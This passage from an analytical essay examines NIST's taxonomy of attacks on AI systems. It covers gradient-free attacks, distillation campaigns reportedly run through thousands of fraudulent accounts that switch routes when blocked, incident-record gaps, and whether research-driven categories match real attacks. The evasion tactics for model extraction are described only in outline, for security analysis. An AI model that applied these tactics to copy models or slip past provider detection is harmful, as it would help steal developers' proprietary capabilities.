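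*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and others, argued that attackers seldom use the optimisation methods that dominate research papers, because simpler tricks work well enough. Hyrum Anderson, one of its authors, later co-wrote NIST's 2025 report. Chatbots have probably strengthened the argument, since anyone can try to manipulate one by typing ordinary sentences. Attacks that don't use gradients can still take considerable engineering. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies automatically switch to another route when one is blocked, and test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures.

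The reported figures for distillation campaigns are unusually large but hard to compare. Lawfare reports that Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Google described a single attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figure combines the activity of several labs. A database could record that activity as one incident, one per lab, one per account or one per exchange.

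Anthropic's figures also suggest why such activity can be hard to notice. They average about 667 exchanges per account, which over 60 days (an invented figure) would be about 11 a day, no more than an ordinary customer might have. The pattern appears only when someone connects the accounts, so the agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share information.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the 12 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and a longer period. The discrepancy does not refute the accusation, but it makes it hard to tell which data went into which model.

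The figures for self-driving cars cover accidents rather than attacks. On a slide headed "the risks are not just anecdotal", Vassilev listed 736 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot since 2019, 17 of them fatal, and attributed none of them to an attacker. Such figures may show that driving software fails in unusual conditions, but NIST's taxonomy excludes failures that nobody caused on purpose. The best-known attack on self-driving cars, in which small markings on a road make a car steer into the opposite lane, comes from a 2021 research paper by Pengfei Jing and others.

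NIST has begun working on better incident records. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. It lists areas for future work, including collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The report covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse, so a database with the same scope would need classes that the taxonomy lacks.

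Until such records exist, nobody can say with much confidence which of NIST's classes are common, because victims choose what to report and some attacks are easier to notice than others. For example, a company can count suspicious accounts, but it may never learn that someone used a few ordinary queries to infer that a patient's data was in its training set.

### Categories taken from research papers

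Critics can argue that NIST's categories reflect what researchers like to study, since NIST describes the taxonomy as covering the "most widely studied and effective attacks". Researchers have reasons to prefer some topics besides how effective the attacks are. An evasion attack on a public set of photographs is easy to test and produces a clear success rate. A fraud that depends on stolen accounts and a company's private logs is much harder to study and may never appear in a paper.

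The 2025 edition partly supports this criticism. Vassilev and colleagues include a section each on real-world evasion and poisoning attacks, but none on real-world privacy attacks. A year and a half later, three US agencies were accusing foreign companies of taking proprietary capabilities from American models. In NIST's scheme, such taking is closest to a privacy compromise.

The usual reply is that defenders cannot wait for an attack to happen before they name it. For example, researchers were copying commercial models through their query interfaces years before the accusations of 2026, so the basic idea of model extraction was already in the taxonomy when governments needed it. Similarly, the class of energy-latency attacks was almost empty in 2010, and researchers built working examples ten years later.

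Both arguments can be right about the same class. Researchers warned that someone could copy a model by querying it, but their work also led to a definition based on parameters, which matter less to a company that only wants useful training examples. Their work didn't prepare defenders for transfer stations and shared subscriptions either, because researchers usually assume that the attacker already has query access and so have little reason to study how a banned customer would get it.

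There are also theoretical reasons not to rely only on past incidents. In his 2024 slides, Vassilev pointed to results showing that some kinds of AI security guarantee are impossible. He also called adversarial training, which he considered the most robust defence known for predictive models, "reactive by construction" when applied to cars. Engineers do not know in advance every road condition that leads to an accident, so they add data from accidents that have already happened when they train the next model.

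In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updates (NIST, 2026). The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems show that no consistent, workable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can settle every statement about arithmetic. A security team that monitors its systems continuously will find new attacks between editions of any taxonomy, and NIST's editions have been more than a year apart.

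This favours keeping classes for attacks seen only in laboratories, as long as readers can tell which ones they are. Otherwise a company may spend as much defending against a theoretical attack as against one that criminals use every week. ATLAS now helps readers tell them apart with a "Technique Maturity" filter, which Cunningham (2026) describes in a post on recent additions. For example, the copy of the "Extract AI Model" entry on PromptRiskDB is rated "realized", which ATLAS uses for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. NIST's 2025 index gives the name and number of each class but no such rating, so readers can't tell from it which classes exist only in experiments.
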